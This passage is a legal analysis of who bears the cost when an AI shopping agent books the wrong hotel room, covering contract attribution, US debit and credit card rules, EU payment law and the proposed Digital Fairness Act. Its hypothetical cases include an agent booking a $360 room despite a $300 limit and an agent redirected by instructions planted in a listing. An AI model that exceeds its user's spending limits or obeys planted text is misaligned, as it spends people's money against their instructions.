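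Both approaches lead to much the same result for a consumer with a wrong hotel booking. No one at the hotel planned to profit from a mistake, and a reasonable hotelier would see nothing strange in the order. The judgment would help a consumer more if a merchant had built a page to trap AI agents, for instance with a pre-ticked insurance policy that only software would miss.

The reasoning is also hard to apply to AI agents. The programs in *Quoine* were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so a court could find out what the programmer had intended. An AI agent can respond differently to the same request, and no single programmer's intention explains a booking, because the provider trained or configured the system and the consumer wrote one sentence. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce can the law of contract adapt* asks whether attributing an autonomous system's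 choices to its user stretches the idea of intention too far. The Australian law firm quotes the legal scholar Lauren Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show enough intention to support a contractual promise. That argument would favour the consumer in case 2. The usual answer is that contract law looks at how things appear to the other party, and the hotel received a clear order.

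In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for incorrect information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral, that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

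The ruling rests on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone relies on. It comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts, but those courts could easily accept the ruling's main idea, that a company can't treat its software as a separate person. This idea helps a consumer who sues a merchant or an agent provider, but it can hurt a consumer in a dispute with an innocent hotel. The hotel can argue that if software is never a separate person, the AI agent's order was the consumer's own.

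### Model rules for unexpected purchases

Two international bodies have drafted rules with AI in mind. The United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has no legal force until a country enacts it. This one covers consumer contracts, but a country's consumer protection rules take priority over it.

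Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide's relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. For a hotel booking, these mostly point to the consumer, though the provider controls many of the settings. An unexpected result isn't enough by itself to prevent attribution. The guide separates attribution from liability and leaves other law to govern any claim against the company that supplied the system.

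Article 8, which countries can leave out, makes an exception to this rule. The hotel can't rely on the booking if the consumer couldn't reasonably have expected it and the hotel knew, or should have known, that the consumer didn't expect it. In case 1, the consumer can probably meet the first condition, since the agent had a clear limit of $300. The consumer can't meet the second, because the hotel never saw the limit. The guide extends the article to interference by third parties, so it can apply to a hijacked agent, but only if the hotel had reason to notice.

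The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, adopted in 2025, are more generous to consumers, though they aren't binding law either. Article 22 limits the attribution of a digital assistant's actions to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. Marie Jull Sørensen, one of the drafters, said the test depends on the assistant's behaviour and not on what the trader knew, according to the institute's summary of the event, *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). A consumer might therefore not be bound by the $360 booking, even though the hotel did nothing wrong.

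Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned at the same event whether this is fair to traders. The rules do cover suppliers' liability to third parties, which might give the hotel someone else to claim from, much as a hotel can claim against a human assistant who had no authority. Tang also doubted that the rules treat assistants as tools, since parts of them resemble agency law. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some provisions might be too rigid and hold back innovation. Article 6 is meant to prevent disputes by requiring suppliers to let consumers confirm or object to a purchase, or opt out entirely.

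Both sets of rules depend on what counts as unexpected, and lawyers don't agree on that. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft, offers businesses three definitions to choose from. An action could be unexpected because it falls outside the contract's terms for using the system, because the parties couldn't reasonably have expected it, or because it departs from the user's settings. If a consumer contract used the last definition, a $360 booking against a $300 limit would clearly count as unexpected, but the booking in Maine would not, because it met every limit the consumer had set.

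Busch (2026) writes in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* that existing EU consumer law gives "little specific guidance" on who bears the risk of such purchases. But under Article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive, an online order doesn't bind the consumer unless the trader gets them to acknowledge explicitly that they must pay, usually by clicking a labelled button. Busch finds it unclear whether an AI agent can give this acknowledgement or whether the human has to confirm separately. Agents that order through an API may never encounter a button. A consumer could argue that none of these orders is binding, including those the agent got right. A court might hesitate to accept that, because it would let consumers cancel any such purchase they regretted.

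### The four bookings

In case 1, the non-refundable room for $360, the hotel can argue that the order was the consumer's act under section 9 of UETA because it came in the consumer's name with a working card, and that a limit the hotel couldn't see doesn't matter. The consumer's best reply is that the provider was legally the consumer's agent and exceeded its actual authority. The hotel would then need to show apparent authority, which requires something the consumer said or did. Giving the provider a name and a card to use at checkout is probably enough, though the consumer could argue that the hotel never knew it was dealing with anyone else's software.

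On these facts the hotel would probably win. The consumer would have a stronger case if the order had come with a record showing the $300 limit and the requirement that the room be refundable. The hotel could not then reasonably believe that the agent had authority to book a $360 room, and it would have reason to know of the mistake. Merchants may therefore prefer not to receive such records unless they can check them automatically and refuse orders that don't match. Whatever the legal theory, a consumer who wants to reject the room should tell the hotel promptly and not stay in it.

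The consumer's position is weakest in case 2. Even a human assistant might have had authority to book in Portland, Maine, if nothing suggested Oregon. But if the consumer's calendar showed a flight to Oregon, an assistant with access to it could not reasonably have believed that the consumer wanted Maine. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the US law firm Goodwin, gives a similar example, in which an agent books a flight that meets every stated preference but allows only one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an unstated condition. Goodwin expects courts to decide such disputes between users and providers case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. None of this gives the hotel in Maine a reason to doubt the order, so the contract with the hotel probably stands.

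In case 3 the consumer doesn't need to deny the contract. The hotel advertised a refundable room, and the consumer can hold it to that promise or seek to cancel because of the false statement. The hotel might answer that its full terms said the room was non-refundable and that the AI agent had read them. Air Canada made a similar argument when it pointed to a page on its website with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. The hotel's argument could be stronger when the customer's software reads both pages in a second. If the provider is the consumer's agent in law, a court may also treat the consumer as knowing what the provider knew.

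If an attacker hijacks the agent, whether the consumer is bound depends largely on how the attacker got in. A thief who logs in to the consumer's account has no authority, and the thief's order isn't the consumer's act. The hotel's best argument is that the consumer was careless. Under the American Law Institute's rule on estoppel, a person who carelessly causes another party to believe that a transaction is on the person's behalf can be liable if that party relied on the belief. A consumer who shared a password or ignored a warning about a strange login could lose on this ground.

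When a prompt injection causes an agent to book a room, the hotel can argue that the consumer chose the tool, gave it access and should bear the risk of its failures. The consumer can argue that the instruction came from the attacker, so the order was no more theirs than one placed by a thief. Older cases about human agents offer little help, because a human assistant would rarely mistake a sentence on a web page for an instruction from their employer. If the hotel planted the text, it knew that the consumer hadn't asked for the room, so article 8 or the ordinary law of mistake would prevent it from relying on the booking.

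## US payment law: unauthorised charges and billing errors

A consumer bound by a hotel booking may still get the money back by disputing the payment with the issuer. In the US, the rules depend on how the agent paid. Regulation E, under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 (EFTA), covers debit cards and other electronic payments from a consumer's bank account. Regulation Z, under the Truth in Lending Act (TILA), covers credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, issues both regulations and an official commentary on how to apply them.

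Both regulations protect consumers against payments made without authority. Regulation Z also helps when a seller doesn't deliver what it agreed to. Neither gives consumers a general right to reverse a purchase made by mistake.

### Debit cards and the access-device exception

Under the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a debit payment is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it, that person had no actual authority to do so, and the consumer "receives no benefit" from it. Apparent authority doesn't count, so the hotel's reasonable belief that it had a valid order makes no difference. On this test alone, the $360 booking in case 1 looks unauthorised, provided the consumer doesn't use the room.

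An exception takes away much of this protection. A payment isn't unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it an "access device", which is a card, code or other means of access to the account. The exception lasts until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* applies it to a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed, and makes the consumer "fully liable". If the same rule covers AI agents, the consumer in case 1 bears the whole $360, not just the $60 over the limit.

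The Consumer Bankers Association's white paper on agent payments lists a benefit to the consumer as one circumstance in which this exception doesn't apply. But under the regulation, a payment that benefits the consumer isn't unauthorised, so staying in a hotel room that an agent booked by mistake hurts the consumer's claim.

The exception doesn't apply when a person obtains an access device through fraud or robbery, so the payments that person makes are unauthorised. The CFPB applies this even when the consumer had willingly shared the account details with someone else. In one example, a consumer gives debit card details to a payment company to set up a mobile wallet, and a fraudster then hacks the consumer's phone and pays with the wallet. This is close to the version of case 4 in which a thief logs in and gives the agent instructions.

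### Whether an AI agent is a "person"

The exception applies only to a "person" who has the access device. Regulation E, as reproduced in the legal database Lexaris, defines a person as "a natural person or an organization", including a corporation. Software is neither, but the agent provider is usually a corporation. The outcome depends on who made the payment and whether the consumer gave that person access.

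The bank's simplest argument is that the consumer gave the access device to the agent provider, which puts the provider in the same position as the co-worker who overspends. If that is right, the consumer pays in cases 1 and 2, and can prevent further losses only by telling the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments.

Replying that the software made the payment, and that software isn't a person, can hurt the consumer's case. If the AI agent is only a tool, the consumer made the payment, so it can't be unauthorised and the bank doesn't need the exception.

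A better argument for the consumer is that the provider made the payment but never received an access device from the consumer. This could work where the agent pays with a token, because the card network supplied the token and only the agent can use it, whereas the CFPB's definition of an access device covers a means of access "that may be used by the consumer". A consumer who typed a card number or bank password into the agent can't use this argument. The bank would reply that the consumer gave the provider access by enrolling the card and approving the token. If that reply failed, the bank would have to show that the provider had actual authority. This would be hard in case 1 but probably possible in case 2, where the agent kept to every limit.

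Law firms and the Consumer Bankers Association differ on how settled the law is. Goodwin calls disputes between users and banks "largely settled". In its view, anyone who shares credentials with another person or an AI is liable for the resulting payments, unless they had already told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. FBT Gibbons expects a similar result but is less certain, and describes a gap in Regulation E that no regulator has addressed. The Consumer Bankers Association treats it as an open question whether a consumer who lets an agent use an account has provided an access device.

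Where consumers shared a password or card number, Goodwin's view looks stronger, because the commentary on co-workers fits the facts once the provider counts as the person given access. The answer is less clear for tokens, and for agents that follow an attacker's planted text. In that version of case 4, the attacker never obtains the access device. The bank can argue that the provider had the consumer's permission to use the account and used it badly. The consumer can argue that the attacker really initiated the payment, and did so by fraud.

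An agent provider may also have duties under Regulation E. A company counts as a financial institution if it issues an access device and agrees with the consumer to provide electronic payment services. The CFPB gives the example of a mobile wallet for debit card payments. A provider that runs such a wallet may therefore have to investigate errors, as the bank does. It might still owe no refund, because the definition of an unauthorised payment excludes payments the financial institution initiated. Under the commentary, consumers aren't liable for erroneous transfers by an institution's employee, but the commentary doesn't mention transfers by its software.

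### What the consumer can lose on a debit card

When a debit payment is unauthorised, the consumer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it. The limits are in *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

- A consumer who reports a lost or stolen access device within two business days of learning of the loss is liable for at most $50.
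- A consumer who reports it later is liable for at most $500.
- If the consumer doesn't report an unauthorised payment within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it, there is no cap on liability for payments made after those 60 days and before the report.

To hold a consumer liable for the larger amounts, the bank has to prove that an earlier report would have prevented the later payments. Benton (2025) gives an example in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. A thief steals a card on January 1, and the consumer learns of it that day. The thief spends $100 on January 2 and $600 on January 6. The bank sends a statement on January 30. The thief spends another $400 on April 10, and the consumer calls the bank on April 11. The consumer can be liable for $900, which is $500 for the January payments plus the full $400 from April.

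The $50 and $500 limits apply only after the loss or theft of an access device. Otherwise, the consumer owes nothing for unauthorised payments made until the 60 days end. This more generous rule should apply if planted text hijacks an agent while the consumer still has the card and every password, assuming the payment counts as unauthorised. If a thief used a stolen password, the bank could argue that the password was a stolen access device and charge the consumer up to $50, or more if the consumer reported the theft late.

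Carelessness doesn't increase these amounts, even if, in the CFPB's example, the consumer wrote the PIN on the debit card. A consumer who ignored a warning about a strange login could therefore lose the contract argument against the hotel and still win the dispute with the bank. Winning that dispute doesn't cancel the contract, so the hotel could in theory still claim the price of the room.

### The bank's investigation

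The consumer can report an error by phone or in writing, and the bank must receive the report within 60 days of sending the first statement that shows the error. *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) sets out the timetable for the bank's investigation. The bank normally has ten business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 calendar days if it first returns the disputed money provisionally, though it may hold back up to $50. The 45-day limit extends to 90 days for some payments, including point-of-sale debit card purchases and payments initiated abroad.

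Under EFTA, the bank must treat a disputed payment as unauthorised unless it can show that the consumer authorised it. It can't delay the investigation until the consumer has complained to the hotel or filed a police report. If it decides against the consumer, it can take back the provisional credit, but it must explain its findings in writing and tell the consumer that they can ask for the documents it relied on. Those documents may help in a later claim against the agent provider.

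The bank's burden of proof helps consumers less than it seems to in agent cases, because the bank may need to show only that the consumer gave the agent access to the account, which the consumer will often admit when complaining.

Wells Fargo updated its terms in November 2026 to tell customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Such terms have limited force, because no agreement can waive a consumer's rights under EFTA. They can't make a customer liable for a payment that is unauthorised under the regulation, and they add nothing where the access-device exception already makes the customer liable.

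### Unauthorised use of a credit card

For credit cards, the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* defines unauthorised use as use by someone without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and without benefit to the cardholder. This test is harder for consumers to meet than the debit test, because the issuer can also rely on apparent authority. State law decides whether the authority existed, so the agency arguments that decide whether the hotel contract is binding also apply here. If giving the provider a name and a card created apparent authority to book the $360 room, the card charge is authorised too.

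The commentary also contains the same rule that a cardholder who gives a card to someone, such as a co-worker or family member, is liable if that person exceeds the authority given, until the cardholder tells the issuer that the person may no longer use the card. Goodwin thinks the test "arguably covers" an agent acting outside its actual authority. The Consumer Bankers Association says it is "at best, unclear" whether letting an AI agent make purchases gives it authority to use the card under Regulation Z. Goodwin's view again fits the commentary better in case 1, where the consumer meant the agent to use the card and the agent used it badly.

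Even a small benefit to the cardholder can defeat a claim of unauthorised use. The association cites *Citibank v. Gifesman*, a 2001 Connecticut case about a man who received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. He couldn't claim unauthorised use, even if a third person had made the charges.

A cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, or the value of what the wrongdoer obtained before the issuer heard about it, if that is less. The cardholder owes nothing when someone without authority orders online using only the details printed on the card. An issuer might still charge the $50 for a payment approved with a stolen fingerprint or passkey, because the zero-liability rule applies only when there is no real identity check.

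The credit rules are also better suited to prompt injection than the debit rules. Under Regulation E's commentary, the wrongdoer must have obtained the access device by fraud or robbery. Regulation Z's commentary also covers a person who "otherwise initiated the transaction" by those means. An attacker who plants instructions for an AI agent on a web page does not obtain the card, but may well have initiated the booking through fraud.

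An issuer must conduct a reasonable investigation before holding the cardholder liable. The CFPB suggests comparing the purchase with the cardholder's past spending and asking whether the user had authority. The issuer can't tell from past spending that the consumer set a $300 limit, so it would need the instruction itself. The consumer can report unauthorised use by phone, and keeps this protection even after missing the 60-day deadline for billing errors.

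### Services not delivered as agreed

Credit card rules also protect consumers whose agent had full authority. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, billing errors include charges for goods or services that the consumer didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver "as agreed". The CFPB's examples include the wrong item, the wrong quantity, late delivery and delivery to the wrong place. Complaints about the quality of something the consumer accepted aren't billing errors.

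This helps most in case 3. The hotel agreed to provide a refundable room but provided a non-refundable one, which is a service "different from that agreed upon". Regulation E has no similar rule. Its list of errors covers unauthorised or incorrect payments and various bookkeeping mistakes, but not a seller's broken promise. A debit cardholder with the same complaint has to rely on the card network's dispute rules or go to the hotel.

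In cases 1 and 2, the hotel delivered exactly what the agent ordered. The guest in case 2 might call a room in Maine "delivery to the wrong location", but the hotel agreed to provide a room in Maine. The guest could instead refuse the room and argue that they never accepted it. Goodwin believe that the rule on acceptance gives consumers more scope to back out of an agent's purchase. They warn merchants that people who simply dislike what an agent chose may claim that they did not accept it or that it was not delivered as agreed. But the CFPB's example of non-acceptance is a consumer who refuses goods because they "did not comply with the contract". If issuers follow that example closely, a guest who rejects a room that matches the booking should lose the dispute.

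The consumer must send a written notice that reaches the issuer within 60 days after the first statement showing the error. The issuer has to acknowledge it within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two full billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Meanwhile, the consumer can withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer can't try to collect it or report it as overdue. The consumer doesn't have to contact the hotel first. After the deadline for resolving the dispute, the issuer can't take back a credit, even if it finds new evidence that there was no error. A hotel or agent provider with useful records therefore has a reason to produce them quickly.

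The 60-day limit doesn't fit travel well. Suppose a hotel charges the card in January for a stay in August, and the consumer tries to cancel in June. On a literal reading, the deadline has passed before the consumer discovers that the listing was false.

These billing-error rights cover purchases through a payment intermediary only if the card charge happens at the time of the purchase and matches its full amount. If a consumer loads $500 from a credit card into an agent's wallet and the agent later spends it on a hotel room, the rights don't cover the room.

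### Claims against the merchant

Regulation Z gives credit cardholders a separate right to use claims against a merchant as a defence against the issuer. If the hotel refuses to settle a genuine dispute, the consumer can refuse to pay the issuer for the room. The right has several limits, set out in the CFPB's text:

- The consumer must first have tried in good faith to settle the matter with the merchant.
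- The purchase must have cost more than $50.
- It must have taken place in the consumer's home state or within 100 miles of their address.
- The consumer can withhold no more than they still owe for the purchase when they first report the dispute.

The limits on price and distance don't apply if the issuer and merchant have certain close links, such as common ownership. All four bookings cost more than $50, but the distance limit is hard to meet for travel because most guests live far from their hotel. State law determines where an online purchase took place. A guest from Chicago would have to argue that the booking happened in Chicago, where they gave the instruction, rather than in Portland.

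This right has no 60-day deadline, so it can help a traveller who discovers a problem late. It does little for someone who pays their card bill in full each month, because by then they owe nothing for the room.

The right also excludes tort claims, which are claims for civil wrongs other than breach of contract, such as the negligent misrepresentation claim that succeeded against Air Canada in a Canadian tribunal. A consumer who booked from a false listing should therefore base the claim on the hotel's broken promise of a refundable room.

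In cases 1 and 2, the consumer has no good claim against an innocent hotel, and so has none to assert against the issuer. This changes if the agent provider is the merchant of record, because the seller is then the party that received the $300 limit and ignored it. The consumer can argue that the room wasn't what they and the provider had agreed.

### Bank transfers and stablecoins

Consumers have fewer rights when an agent pays directly from a bank account than when it pays by credit card. Regulation E covers most electronic transfers from bank accounts. It lets the consumer dispute a transfer as unauthorised, but gives no right to dispute one because a hotel, for example, broke its promise.

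Consumers have less protection when they pay by wire transfer. According to Goodwin, these transfers come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of state laws. If the bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if it was unauthorised.

Stablecoin payments through x402 offer the least protection, because nobody has a right to reverse them. FBT Gibbons concludes that Regulation E's protection against unauthorised payments doesn't apply to them. The Consumer Bankers Association says only that there are questions about how the regulation applies to cryptocurrency. The regulation covers consumer accounts that a financial institution holds directly or indirectly, so it is hard to apply to a wallet that the consumer alone controls. A consumer has a better argument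 for coverage if a company holds the stablecoins.

Many stablecoin issuers can freeze or undo transactions, but according to FBT Gibbons, most do so only at the request of a court or government body, which isn't practical for a $280 hotel room. The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, regulates stablecoin issuers' reserves and the redemption of their coins for dollars, but gives consumers no dispute process like the one in Regulation E. The hotel can still choose to refund the money, and the consumer can still sue.

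The table shows the likely results under federal payment law alone. Card network rules may give cardholders more.

| Booking | Debit card | Credit card | Stablecoin through x402 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limits broken | Probably no refund, unless the consumer never gave the provider an access device | Probably no refund; the consumer can try arguing non-acceptance | No right to reverse |
| 2. Vague instruction misread | No refund | Probably no refund | No right to reverse |
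| 3. False listing | No right under Regulation E | Good claim, as a billing error or against the merchant | No right to reverse; claim against the hotel only |
| 4. Thief logs in | Refund, less $50 at most if reported promptly | Refund, less $50 at most | No right to reverse |
| 4. Planted text | Disputed | Disputed, but the wording on fraud favours the consumer | No right to reverse |

### What banks, regulators and Congress have done

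The Consumer Bankers Association's white paper, published in January 2026, identifies the same main gaps: the access-device exception, the meaning of authority under Regulation Z, and new payment methods that may lack card protections. It warns that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes, which "could be costly". The association suggests that banks, merchants and AI developers agree on private rules, as the card networks did, and doesn't ask for immediate new regulation. Its members have an interest in the outcome, since a narrower access-device exception would move losses from consumers to banks, at least initially.

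JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America have restricted AI agents' access to customers' accounts, Albu reported in October in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026). Citi still lets customers share read-only data with certain services. Bank of America intends to keep its restriction while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the use of agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and possibly lead to litigation.

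As of early December 2026, neither the CFPB nor Congress appears to have changed these rules to deal with AI agents. In August 2025, the CFPB began to reconsider who can access a consumer's financial data as their representative, and whether that representative must act in the consumer's interest. As FBT Gibbons point out, the outcome will affect which AI companies can offer these services, but it won't determine who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

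Lawmakers in Congress considered AI agents and stablecoins in early September 2026 (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money*, 2026). At about the same time, House Republicans introduced a bill to change the CFPB's funding and its powers to make and enforce rules (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Rewrite CFPB Supervision and Enforcement Rules*, 2026). The CFPB is the agency best placed to clarify the access-device exception, but its powers may change before it does so.

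PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (December 2026) reports that regulators are examining whether banks are unfairly trying to use their terms to hold customers liable for what AI agents do. Regulators could make banks rewrite those terms, but the exception in Regulation E would remain until the CFPB or Congress changed it, or a court read it narrowly.

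## European and British rights to cancel, refund and dispute

Consumers in the EU and the UK can return most things they buy online within 14 days without giving a reason. US federal law has no such rule for online shopping. When an AI agent orders the wrong item, this right can limit the cost of the mistake to the return postage. The right doesn't cover a hotel room for fixed dates, so a guest with a wrong booking has to dispute the payment or make a claim.

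Most of the law that applies today is older than shopping agents. The EU's new Payment Services Regulation and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 are separate laws, despite their similar names.

| Rule | Where | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Rights Directive | EU | In force |
| Second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) | EU | In force |
| Payment Services Regulation | EU | Negotiators agreed on it in 2025; doesn't apply yet |
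| Digital Fairness Act | EU | Proposal |
| Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 | UK | In force |
| Payment Services Regulations 2017 | UK | In force; the Treasury is reviewing them |
| Consumer Credit Act 1974, section 75 | UK | In force |

### The 14-day right to withdraw

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive gives consumers 14 days to cancel a distance contract, and the UK has nearly the same rules in its 2013 regulations. Distance contracts include online purchases from a business but not from a private seller. *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), by BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, describes this as a right to cancel "for any reason without justification to the seller". The 14 days start on delivery for goods and on the day of the contract for services.

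Suppose an agent orders a €40 water filter that doesn't fit. The consumer can cancel by telling the seller within 14 days of delivery, and then has another 14 days to send the filter back. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, but can wait until the filter arrives or the consumer proves it was sent. The consumer usually pays for the return, and may get a smaller refund if they used the filter more than they needed to check it. Nobody has to establish whether the agent broke a limit or misread a request, and the consumer doesn't have to mention the agent.

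Since June 2026, EU sellers who take orders through a website or app must also offer a withdrawal function there. An agent that can place an order could probably use this function to cancel it.

The right to cancel does not cover some purchases, including made-to-order goods, food that spoils quickly and sealed hygiene products that the consumer has opened. Consumers also lose the right to cancel a download once it starts, if they expressly agreed to the immediate start and acknowledged that they would lose the right. If an AI agent ticks the box to confirm this, it is unclear whether the consumer has acknowledged anything. Busch raised the same doubt about an agent clicking the button that commits a buyer to pay.

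Sellers must tell consumers about their right to withdraw before the purchase. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* lists other information they must give, such as the total price and the conditions for ending the contract. If a seller doesn't explain the right to withdraw, the consumer can have up to 12 extra months to use it. An agent that orders through an API may receive the required information and never show it to the consumer. The seller would argue that informing the agent was enough, but the directive dates from 2011 and has no rule on this.

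Travel is the largest gap for people who use agents. The right to cancel does not cover holiday and hotel accommodation, car rental, catering or leisure services if the contract sets a date or period. The directive's reason is that the business has set aside capacity that it may struggle to fill if the customer withdraws. Flights and train tickets are also excluded. The right therefore covers none of the four hotel bookings, even if the guest notices the mistake five minutes later. The guest can cancel only if the hotel's own terms allow it.

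### Consent to a payment under EU law

A guest who can't cancel with the hotel can turn to the issuer. Under PSD2, which has applied since 2018, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. Consent can cover one payment or a series, and must take the form that the payer and the issuer agreed on. If the issuer's terms treat a spending mandate as consent, a purchase within that mandate is authorised even if the consumer never saw it.

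PSD2 has no equivalent of the US access-device exception, which can make consumers liable for whatever someone buys with a card the consumer gave them. In case 1, a European consumer can argue that they consented to pay at most $300, so the $360 payment was unauthorised. The issuer can reply that the agent was the consumer's tool, so its consent at checkout counted as the consumer's. PSD2 doesn't settle who can consent for the payer, so the answer depends on national contract and agency law. The consumer has a better chance than under US debit card rules, but the outcome is uncertain.

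The issuer must also normally check the payer's identity through strong customer authentication, which requires at least two of something the payer knows (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and a physical feature (such as a fingerprint). For an online purchase, the check must be tied to a specific amount and payee, and the payer must be able to see both. A consumer who approved a $360 payment on a screen showing these details would struggle to deny consenting to it.

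Pinsent Masons' *What New Rules for Agentic AI in Payments Might Look Like* argues that these checks suit payments made by people, but not agents that make many purchases on their own. The law firm was writing about the UK, but UK rules come from the same directive. An agent can avoid a new check for each purchase only in some cases. For example, issuers can skip the check for some online payments of up to €30 and some low-risk payments of up to €500.

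If the issuer doesn't require the check and the payment is unauthorised, the consumer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently. Issuers therefore have a financial reason to insist on the check, and the check stops many agents from buying on their own.

### Proof and refunds under PSD2

When a consumer denies having authorised a payment, the issuer must show that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical fault affected the payment. A record that someone used the card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. The issuer must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them to the national authority.

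The consumer must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months. This limit suits travel better than the 60 days US consumers usually have.

If a card or login is lost, stolen or misused, the consumer may have to pay up to €50 of the resulting losses. This limit does not apply if the consumer was grossly negligent, but the issuer has to supply evidence of that. The issuer might accuse a consumer of gross negligence for typing a banking password into an agent's chat window, especially if the bank's terms forbid sharing passwords. It would be much harder to call a consumer negligent for using a token that the issuer had approved for the agent.

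These rules clearly help a consumer in case 4 when a thief has logged in, because the consumer never consented to the thief's booking. They are harder to apply when planted text causes the booking. PSD2 doesn't require the attacker to have obtained the card, which avoids one difficulty under US debit rules. But if the booking stays within a mandate that the consumer approved, the issuer can argue that the consumer consented in advance, so a hijacked booking is easier to dispute if it breaks the consumer's limits.

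In case 2 the agent stayed within its instructions, so the payment for the room in Maine was probably authorised. The payment in case 3 was authorised too, since authorisation under PSD2 doesn't depend on whether the hotel's listing was true. EU law gives consumers some rights against a lender whose loan finances a specific purchase, but ordinary credit cards generally don't qualify. The guest has to claim against the hotel or use the card network's chargeback rules.

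PSD2 also allows refunds of some authorised payments, and one of these rights could apply in case 1. That right covers payments initiated by or through the merchant, such as card payments, when the consumer didn't agree to an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. The consumer has eight weeks to ask for a refund, and the issuer then has ten business days to refund the full amount or explain its refusal.

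A consumer who set a $300 limit could argue that they never agreed to an exact amount and had no reason to expect $360. The issuer would probably reply that the agent accepted the exact price at checkout. Even if the consumer won that argument, the refund right doesn't apply when the merchant's bank is outside the EU. It therefore wouldn't cover a payment to an Oregon hotel through a US bank, but it might apply if a European booking site is the merchant of record.

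When an agent pays directly from a bank account, its provider may need a licence as a payment initiation service, a business that starts bank payments at a customer's request. The bank still has to refund an unauthorised payment first, so the consumer doesn't have to work out which company was at fault. The bank can then recover the money from the licensed provider if the provider was responsible, and the provider has to prove that its part of the payment went correctly.

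### What the new Payment Services Regulation changes

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. It will replace most of these rules and apply directly in every EU country. PSD2 will continue to govern payments during the transition period, until late 2027 at the earliest.

The main changes concern fraud. Banks will have to check that the name and account number on a transfer match, and will be liable for losses if they lack the required fraud controls. A customer tricked by someone posing as their bank will be entitled to a full refund after reporting the fraud to the police and the bank. Online platforms that leave fraudulent content up after learning of it may have to reimburse the banks that refunded the victims.

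None of this helps much if an agent books the wrong room by mistake. The refund for bank impersonation wouldn't ordinarily cover a payment caused by planted text either, because an attacker can redirect an agent without pretending to be a bank. The rule on platforms may be more useful. If a booking site knew that a listing contained hidden instructions for agents and left it up, a bank that had refunded a victim might have a claim against the site.

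### Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The EU's first detailed rules for agents that make contracts are still in draft. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation and add new rules for digital markets. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have not yet taken positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the final law enters into force.

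Article 26 covers companies that offer consumers software capable of making contracts without human intervention. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by the Irish law firm William Fry, explains that this includes a shop's own assistant as well as an independent agent that buys from many shops. The first time consumers use the agent, they must choose one of three settings:

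- They confirm every contract.
- They confirm only contracts that meet criteria they have set, such as a price above a certain amount.
- They let the agent make contracts without confirmation.

Consumers can change the setting at any time. When they have to confirm a contract, the agent must first show them the key information about it.

The agent must also disclose any payment that its provider receives for proposing a contract, and any conflict of interest involving the merchant. If either exists, the agent has to ask for confirmation even if the consumer chose full autonomy. An agent funded by subscriptions could therefore buy without asking, while one that earns commission would have to ask first. William Fry describes this as "making autonomy the privilege of the unconflicted". A shop's own assistant may have to ask every time if the shop's preference for its own products counts as a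 conflict.

This could expose hidden commissions, but not every kind of bias. A provider might have nothing to disclose if it has no commercial link to the site its model tends to choose.

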